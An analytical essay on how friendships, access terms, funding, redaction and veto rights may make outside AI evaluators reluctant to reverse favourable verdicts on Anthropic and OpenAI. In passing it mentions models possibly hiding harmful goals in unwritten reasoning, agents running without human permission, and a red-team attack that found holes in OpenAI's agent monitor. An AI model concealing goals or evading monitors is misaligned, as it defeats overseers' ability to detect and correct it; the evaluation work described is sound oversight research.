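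The same article describes a test on 139 professional auditors from one of the largest accounting firms, who judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined that they had been hired by the company, and the rest by a firm that did business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules. Experience evidently did not remove the bias, which appeared even though imagining a client is a much weaker influence than having one.

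Both studies test first judgements and didn't require anyone to take back a valuation, so they explain a slanted endorsement better than a later silence. They are still relevant to that silence because they suggest that many people who give a slanted verdict believe it. A heavier penalty for concealment will have little effect on a validator that sincerely thinks it has nothing to conceal.

### Friends inside the companies

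Reassurance from other people has the most influence when evidence is ambiguous, and AI evaluators work with a lot of ambiguous evidence. In its November 2026 assessment, METR reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of what they had seen. An evaluator in that position will naturally ask someone at the company what a strange result means. An answer from a friend whose judgement the evaluator has trusted for years will carry more weight than the same answer from a stranger.

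METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", in a statement that Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. In the same statement, METR says it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff.

Gyges thinks these ties would probably require METR to recuse itself if it were held to the standard for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and so would one whose managers had such a history with the client's managers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised embedded evaluators such as METR lasting access and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges answers that bank supervisors work for the government, while METR's staff would mostly spend their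 working day with their own friends or their boss's friends.

A junior evaluator who knows nobody at the company may still need a manager's agreement to reopen a favourable review, and the manager may have friends there.

Other ties have come to light since METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR. According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models.

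This reply has some merit, because people who have built frontier models know where hidden problems tend to be, and friends inside a company may tell them things that a stranger would never hear. Suppose a well-connected evaluator finds 80% of serious problems and an unconnected one finds 50%. If the unconnected evaluator reports everything it finds, the connected one protects the public better only if it recognises and reports more than 62.5% of what it comes across. Nobody has measured either figure for AI evaluators, so the argument from expertise can't settle the matter alone.

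Auditing research gives some reason to worry about the second figure. In *Do School Ties Between Auditors and Client Executives Influence Audit Outcomes?*, Guan, Su and colleagues (2016) found that auditors of listed companies in China were more likely to give a favourable opinion when they had attended the same university as the client's executives, particularly if the client was in financial trouble. A shared university is a weaker tie than friendship or marriage. But auditors who know their clients may have better information about them, and the study pools first opinions with later ones.

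METR's record contains evidence against simple favouritism. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and development, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR found that Anthropic's survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and framing. METR published this criticism despite its friendships at Anthropic. But this was its first verdict on that section, so it did not have to tell readers that an earlier favourable verdict was wrong, which is harder than disappointing people it knows.

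Rules on independence tend to cover money more fully than friendship. Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator could meet these conditions while living with an Anthropic engineer. Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes a similar approach in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company, but none of the four rules it lists there mentions friends or family.

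A second opinion may not come from an outsider either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds the same people at several evaluators. One METR board member, for example, used to be a founding adviser to Transluce, which also evaluates AI models. An evaluator that asks its peers to check a doubtful result may therefore be asking people who know both the reviewers and those being reviewed.

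### What readers can do with a disclosed tie

METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. The case for disclosure is that readers who know about a conflict can trust the verdict a little less, while the public still benefits from scarce expertise.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people make this adjustment properly. They had 147 students either estimate the value of coins in jars or advise the estimators. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, while the advisers could study it closely before suggesting a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and in one version the estimators knew this.

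| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimate, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure did make the estimators more sceptical. Their estimates averaged about $6 below the advice, compared with a little over $3 when they didn't know of the conflict. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, so the estimates were still higher than without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that others felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

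Later experiments give mixed evidence on how general this is. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) failed to reproduce the harm in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and more of them avoided one when they would have to disclose it. This result is more hopeful for AI evaluation, since an evaluator that had to publish its reviewers' friendships might choose different reviewers.

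All three experiments concern first advice and financial incentives. An evaluator's friendships probably don't tempt it to exaggerate on purpose, so evaluators may not show the rise seen in the advisers' figures. But the difficulty of discounting advice properly does apply to readers of a review, who need to know how strong a tie is, which reviewer has it and whether it makes that reviewer more lenient or harsher. A friend on a company's safety team may even want the evaluator to be harsher. METR's statement that "some" staff have strong ties to AI companies gives readers none of this information about a particular review.

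Standard forms can also miss a tie. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes minimum conditions for independent evaluation, including a checklist question on whether any reviewer also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that METR could answer "No" for its November assessment of Anthropic even though one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, but a reader who relied on the checklist answer would not have learned of the talks. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

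Disclosure also usually happens when a validator publishes, but friendships can grow over months of embedded work afterward. Readers would need to know whether the people who later examine new evidence also gave the first verdict, and how close they have become to the developer's staff since. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. An accountant could do this despite the shortage of AI expertise, because asking who lives with whom doesn't require knowing how to test a model.

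## How access, money and contracts restrain AI evaluators

The developer decides whether an evaluator gets access, often supplies the materials it works with, can usually remove passages from its report, and chooses whether to invite it back. A validator that speaks up might therefore lose access or income, and this potential loss is A in the decision rule.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR explains that it relies on strong working relationships with AI companies, and that this influenced the terms it offered them and smaller decisions along the way. The report covers a pilot study, run in early 2026, of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR wanted to assess the risk that such agents might start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model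 and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose in the public report.

### Who lets the evaluator in

METR let every company withdraw without the public learning that the company had left or why. Each company had this option until it approved some non-public information for the report. Since approval came after the private reports, a company could apparently have read what METR had written about it and then dropped out. METR says it offered this option, among other terms, because it needed good relations.

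All four companies stayed, and nothing suggests that a fifth left, but readers would not have known if one had. Suppose an evaluator starts with 20 companies, 5 of them have a serious problem, and 3 of those 5 leave silently. The report then covers 17 companies, 2 of which have the problem. Even if the evaluator reports everything it found about those 17, a reader who assumes they represent the industry would estimate that 12% of companies have the problem, when the true share is 25%.

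An evaluator could discourage companies from leaving or refusing access by assuming the worst about any that did. In notes on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research explains why this is difficult. If assessors score a secretive company on their best guess, the company gains from secrecy whenever it is doing worse than they guess. If they mark it down for secrecy, outsiders can no longer take the scores at face value, and the company can tell its own staff that the assessors have no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, which rated AI companies on safety, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because Google disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. The sceptical buyers in Milgrom's model can assume the worst without this problem because they only need to convince themselves.

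A third approach is to tell readers what the developer refused. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can ask for more access during their six weeks at the company, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but they give OpenAI a say in who reviews it.

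OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

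Even generous access can be temporary. In September 2026, Gyges argued that Anthropic could revoke at will any authority METR had over the company. A month later, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access.

Access also limits who inside an evaluator can notice a problem. According to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about its work on a non-public model, including which developer it is working with, and they discuss it by codename. This protects the developer's secrets, but a colleague with no stake in the relationship, who might have seen sooner that an old verdict needed correcting, may not know that the new evidence exists.

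### Who pays

METR is funded mainly by donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. But it uses a significant amount of free tokens (the units in which companies measure the use of their models) for its evaluations, research and engineering. If a company stopped supplying them, METR could still pay its staff, but it would have to buy the tokens or do less research.

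Anthropic also supplies the six METR employees in its offices with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is slightly at odds with Anthropic's condition that evaluators should not depend on it operationally. Anyone who tests unreleased models on a developer's premises must depend on the developer to some extent. Transluce is in a similar position at OpenAI, where it takes no payment but uses the company's computing power, devices and desks.

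Other evaluators may take the fees that OpenAI offers. The company promises that payment never depends on the results, so they can publish a harsh report and still be paid. But the promise does not cover future contracts, and a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time.

Goodfire's position is harder to classify. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's work there, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The prospect of a sale to OpenAI could give Goodfire a reason to be lenient, while an investor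 that competes with OpenAI might not mind harsh findings. The reported refusal to sell is also some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

### Who may edit

The companies in METR's pilot could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR pointed out a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it concedes was a subjective judgement. At the top of the report, it told readers that no other redacted information was important to those conclusions. Companies also removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark those redactions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, to maintain good relations.

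A reader who saw no warning could therefore infer only that METR thought any missing information wasn't vital. That isn't good enough, because METR says its relationships affected its judgement calls, and deciding which redactions to mention was one of them.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. If a report states that one of four unnamed companies lacks a safeguard, readers can assign each company only a 25% chance of being the one at fault, and that company suffers little more than the rest. Shlegeris argues that comparisons help put pressure on companies but make it riskier for them to share private information. An evaluator that mostly wants to tell the public how large the overall risk is may therefore learn more by avoiding comparisons.

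METR gave readers more information in its November assessment of Anthropic, despite the company's heavy redactions. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted withheld.

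Apollo Research, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, has negotiated a limit on the reasons for a redaction. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rules out the crudest censorship but may not rule out much else, since the evidence for an unfavourable finding will often be confidential, and OpenAI can then give confidentiality as its reason. Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly may matter more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement.

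Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, argues that publishing the evidence is also what keeps evaluators honest. If outside scientists can read what an evaluator relied on and how it reasoned, they can tell which evaluators are competent and tough, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in fell short of this ideal, because METR published its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks that a careful reader can interpret its findings about as well as its authors can.

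Redaction stops readers from finding errors in the evidence behind an evaluator's verdict. Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering" for a report whose conclusion rests on facts it does not state, and says the term isn't meant as criticism. The practice is sometimes the only way to learn anything about a company's secrets. But if the hidden evidence turns out to be wrong after an endorsement, only the evaluator and the developer are likely to notice, and both have reasons to leave the verdict alone.

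### Who may stop publication

Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 show that its standard terms required evaluators to get written approval before publishing. The terms also classed the evaluator's own work product and the terms themselves as confidential, so an evaluator whose report OpenAI had blocked might have been unable to tell anyone about the approval requirement. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but most AI models are out of date by then.

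METR had needed companies' approval for certain evaluation reports in some of its earlier work, but none of the four companies in its pilot had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor edits to correct or add facts. An individual company could still achieve much of what a veto would by silently leaving the pilot, if it left early enough.

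Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR's embedded team publishes. Terms can vary within one company. In 2026, Anthropic held but never used a veto over at least one of METR's reviews of its risk reports.

OpenAI's new agreements contain narrower bans. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. It can tell the company if it finds that one of them deceives its users, and it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will hear only about released models. Because Transluce announced this in advance, readers know not to treat its silence about internal models as reassurance.

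Apollo Research may not publish anything it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That is much better than a ban readers don't know about. But an employee's remark is often the first sign of a problem that is hard to prove from documents, and readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

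Developers may also ask evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles for assessors OpenAI published in September 2026 include time to fix problems before findings are published. Publishing a security hole immediately could help attackers. A delay with a fixed end does little to encourage silence, because the evaluator already has a date on which it must publish. But if the developer can keep asking for more time, the evaluator may find it harder to publish each month.

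The table sets these terms side by side, with OpenAI's 2025 contract as a baseline.

| Arrangement | Payment | Redaction right | Veto right | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard contract, 2025 | Offered, never tied to results | Covered by the approval requirement | Yes, through written approval | Contract terms are themselves confidential |
| METR's industry pilot, early 2026 | None, but free model use | Yes, for non-public information | No | Yes, and METR noted those it judged highly relevant |
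| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | None, but equipment and workspace | Yes, for non-public information | No | Yes, including whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI's general policy is to offer fees not tied to results | Yes, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Over employees' statements that OpenAI has not confirmed and Apollo cannot establish independently | Yes, including their effect on conclusions |
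| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | None, but computing costs covered | Yes, for intellectual property and other non-public information | Over results on internal-only models | Yes, if they meaningfully affected conclusions |

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers an assessment of the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. METR will set the priorities within that run but still has to negotiate any access beyond it.

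### Who decides on the next engagement

METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims about a company, and says these claims were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Careful researchers often leave out such claims, but METR mentions doing so while describing how its need for good relations affected its work, and it doesn't mention leaving out flattering claims on the same grounds. It stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should see.

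These omissions show an evaluator with no company funding adjusting what it wrote for the sake of a relationship. They came before publication, so they are not examples of silence after vouching. But the same evaluator would have at least as much reason for caution if a new finding contradicted its published work, because it would also risk embarrassment.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum conditions, is an attempt to define what independence requires. It bars the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as equity stakes. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

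Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with the way future access can influence current evaluations. He illustrates this with an invented evaluator who is assessing a company he founded with his sister. During the evaluation, she offers him a well-paid job there. He worries that he will lose the job and never be invited back unless his report is glowing, so he writes a favourable one. The checklist has no item specifically about any of this. As a real example of a gap in the standard, Bak-Coleman notes that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but that the report's checklist does not mention his recent employment there.

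Another question could easily close the gap over recent employment. Future access is a harder problem, because an evaluator can sell its shares or turn down a job, but it cannot give up hope of future access without giving up this kind of work. Disclosure can still help a little. Transluce has told readers that it and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, and that they have not settled the details. Transluce's six weeks of work on the pilot begin in early December, so it will be finishing about when OpenAI decides how much it can see next.

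This lever is weaker when an evaluator works with more developers. In the earlier example, the endorser with L at 16 would speak only if it put the chance of exposure above 50%. If its A of 5 were spread equally over five developers, it would lose only 1 by offending one of them, and the threshold would fall to 25%. This assumes that the other four don't take a harsh report as a warning about how the evaluator might treat them. Redwood Research has almost no such dependence. Shlegeris says that losing official relationships with developers would disappoint Redwood but not threaten its existence.

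A reader who commented on METR's summary of its pilot thought that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true of any single evaluator, because a developer can replace it. Anthropic already works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR. But developers also need evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and there are few credible ones. A public break with METR would embarrass either company, which gives METR some bargaining power, at least while it is willing to make the break public.

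### What evaluators would know without access

One reply to these complaints is that evaluators would have less to report without voluntary access. Four competing companies voluntarily showed METR their most capable internal models. METR says its pilot involved more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations. If METR had refused to allow silent exits or redactions, some of the companies might have declined to take part, and the public might have had no report. Mowshowitz is similarly glad that OpenAI's November agreements exist, but he insists that they fall short of what Altman promised.

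The results so far give this reply some support. Even with redactions, METR's November assessment of Anthropic raised widespread concern about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could not have written it without access, or found the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring systems without getting inside them.

But the reply does not justify every condition that a developer attaches to access. Some conditions protect real secrets, such as a training method that a rival could copy. A silent exit lets a company leave without explaining why, which protects no such secret. METR needed to offer this only if the companies would have refused to join without it, and METR has not said that any of them made it a condition.

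The argument also compares a restricted report only with no report, which leaves out research that needs no special access. Evaluators can test released models, investigate public incidents and analyse what companies publish. Transluce says that it will continue to do fully public research, and that embedded assessments cannot replace other kinds of transparency and oversight. An evaluator that does such research would lose less if a developer withdrew its access, and it can publish findings that no developer can edit.

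### The firings at OpenAI

Even evaluators with access need employees to tell them where to look. Von Arx says that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. This is why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public on 1 October 2026, matters. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and METR's contact Tomek Korbak, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

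OpenAI says it investigated and found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not link the firings to the break-in or to anyone's communication with METR, and it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It has not published the details.

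The researchers gave their side in a four-page letter on 8 October and in their own posts. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they never finished doing so. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. The three also deny that they leaked concerns to the press about monitoring one of OpenAI's models.

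Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right. Talking to METR may have been Korbak's job, but someone can break confidentiality rules while doing their job. OpenAI may also have good reasons for not publishing the details of a dismissal. But a company that wanted to punish someone for being too open with an evaluator could describe that openness as mishandling sensitive information, since it involves sharing such information.

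The letter also expressed the fear that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR, but OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR less than six weeks after the letter appeared. It is harder to judge whether the firings have reduced outside auditors' access. The November agreements give narrower access than Altman promised on 12 September, before the firings, but OpenAI may have narrowed it for other reasons, such as security.

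Under one of the new rules, OpenAI has a list of employees whom Apollo Research may talk to. NPR reports that if someone who is not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Employees on the list may be safer than before, because nobody can easily accuse them of talking to an evaluator without permission, but those who aren't on it cannot raise a concern with Apollo in confidence. This may affect the people most likely to have concerns, since employees who disagree with their managers about safety may be the least likely to be listed.

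The effect on these employees is the same whichever account of the firings is true. They have seen the company dismiss METR's main technical contact, and they have heard him say his conversations with METR were the reason. Because OpenAI has not said publicly what he did wrong, they may not know how much they can safely tell an evaluator. A cautious employee will answer only what they are asked. The researchers say colleagues are already afraid to speak up, though nobody outside the company has measured this.

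If employees do say less, evaluators will find fewer problems. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI systems, the validator found and reported 160 of the 200 serious problems, so 4.8% of the systems it was silent about (40 of 840) had a serious problem. If employees stop giving it hints and it finds only 100, that share rises to 11.1% (100 of 900), even though it still reports everything it knows.

Employees' fear also makes it safer for an evaluator to hide what it does find. Employees' claims led to the Avandia settlement, and an employee who had told an evaluator about a flaw would be well placed to prove later that the evaluator knew. If employees think they would lose their jobs for telling an evaluator, q falls, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access has less reason to speak.

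## What AI evaluators and government institutes said after their first verdicts

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. It went from reading documents to having staff inside the company, so it had more access to lose. Its criticism didn't become milder, even though that is what we'd expect if access keeps evaluators quiet. But METR seldom had to say that one of its earlier verdicts was wrong.

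### Four reviews in a year

In October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Their main disagreement was about reasoning that a model does not write down. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not hide harmful goals on complex tasks without leaving signs. METR thought the model might have learned in training not to mention such goals, and might act on them by something like instinct. It considered this unlikely and did not change its verdict.

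An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had revised its report to address many of the objections, though the drop could also mean that METR gave way. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the report. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but managed only one interview before publication.

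Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a nondisclosure agreement before publication and made no changes. They had an informal understanding that the review was meant to catch confidential information, not to approve the conclusions.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on Opus 4.6, though it was now more worried about hidden misbehaviour because it knew of some minor cases that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR published two reviews together, one of Anthropic's original report and one of a revised version, and recommended that people read the first. It did the same in May. Publishing both reviews lets readers see which criticisms the evaluator dropped and what the developer changed in return.

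The May review covered the risk that AI would automate research and development. METR agreed that this risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because there were no public reports that the model had automated any important field. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". The objection that mattered most later was that Anthropic had overlooked a middle possibility, in which AI substantially speeds up AI research well before it can do all of the work.

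METR's web summaries of the March and May reviews give no terms for redaction or veto. In the updated May review, METR added that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. METR had been more thorough in October 2025 and March 2026, when it judged whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

The review of October 2026 covered misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, in high-stakes settings. It gave the reviewers the least access and Anthropic the most formal control. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026 and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed all of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments and kept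 their conclusions. An unused veto is only partly reassuring, because reviewers who know about it may leave out what they expect the company to block. METR had agreed to these terms before Anthropic promised evaluators deeper access, and METR expected different terms in future.

### The assessment of November 2026

On 5 November METR published both a review of Anthropic's August claims about automated research and its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to this work for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

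METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

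In the review published the same day, METR called catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the company's private report as less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

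The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false, but it left out how close the guess was to 2 and how unsure the company was. Someone who had read only the public report could not have noticed the omissions. METR had both versions, so it noticed them, and it had enough freedom to publish the comparison.

METR could not publish much else because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help its rivals, which METR reported without endorsing. METR warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

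Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. This brought it close to METR's position, but it did not concede that the July models had met the threshold.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, that the missing information was commercially sensitive, and that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) asked the same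 day, in a letter of the same title, for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

Byrne has the better of this exchange. The risk of helping rival developers is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it's a much weaker reason not to show it to a few legislators who promise to keep it secret. Anthropic could still object that a committee might leak, or that its members couldn't interpret the data without expert help. White's letter raises neither point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the company. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

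### How much the criticism cost METR

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions in October 2025, March and May, then publicly disputed an important claim in November. On its face, this is evidence against the idea that endorsers go quiet. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so its researchers also seem to have accepted evidence that contradicted their expectations.

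But METR did not have to take back its agreement that catastrophic risk was low. It disputed something Anthropic had written in August, and it had already warned in May that the company was neglecting partial acceleration. The embarrassment of reversing an earlier judgement (R in the decision rule) was therefore close to zero, and the November report could even have made METR look far-sighted.

The finding also suited Anthropic in some ways. Its chief executive had been arguing since September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. An outside report of rapid acceleration supported that message. News that its products are improving twice as fast as before is also not obviously bad for a company preparing to sell shares. A report that Anthropic's safeguards had failed would have been a harder test of METR's willingness to offend.

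METR did take some risks. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is cost A in the decision rule. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped, partway through, a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, and it could have left the check out without readers noticing, since they had never heard of it. It also reported that the team member who had been discussing a job with Anthropic had turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

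METR's conduct towards OpenAI is further evidence. On 26 June 2026, METR published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. On 22 October, three weeks after it became public that METR's main contact at OpenAI had been fired, METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee had attacked the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They had found several new vulnerabilities. The results applied to the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so at least three months passed before the public heard of them. OpenAI says it has since patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the patches. Allowing time for patching is a good reason for some delay.

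METR risks less by being this candid than most evaluators would. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, none of which depends on a developer's goodwill. A small evaluator with one large client might behave differently, so METR's record doesn't show how evaluators behave in general.

Because of the redactions, the public knows that METR criticised Anthropic but can't tell whether the criticism was as strong as the hidden evidence justified. Mowshowitz reads METR as hinting that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already, based on METR's report and the company's policy. METR itself said only that this was "plausible" for the July models. The two statements cover different dates, so they don't conflict, but Cotra,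 writing personally, was blunter than METR.

### Government institutes

A government institute usually needs a developer's permission to see an unreleased model, so it may also have reason to stay quiet, even though it doesn't need the developer's money and can't easily go out of business. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. Its whole way of working depends on seeing the most advanced models before release.

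Anthropic showed in September how weak that position is. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Some people in Britain feared that only Washington would now review the most advanced models. By December both sides were describing a warm relationship. The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told an MP in a written answer on 3 December that the institute had "strong relationships" with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). He did not mention the refusal, and had no duty to, because the MP had asked about talks with the United States. But anyone who read only his answer would think that access was secure.

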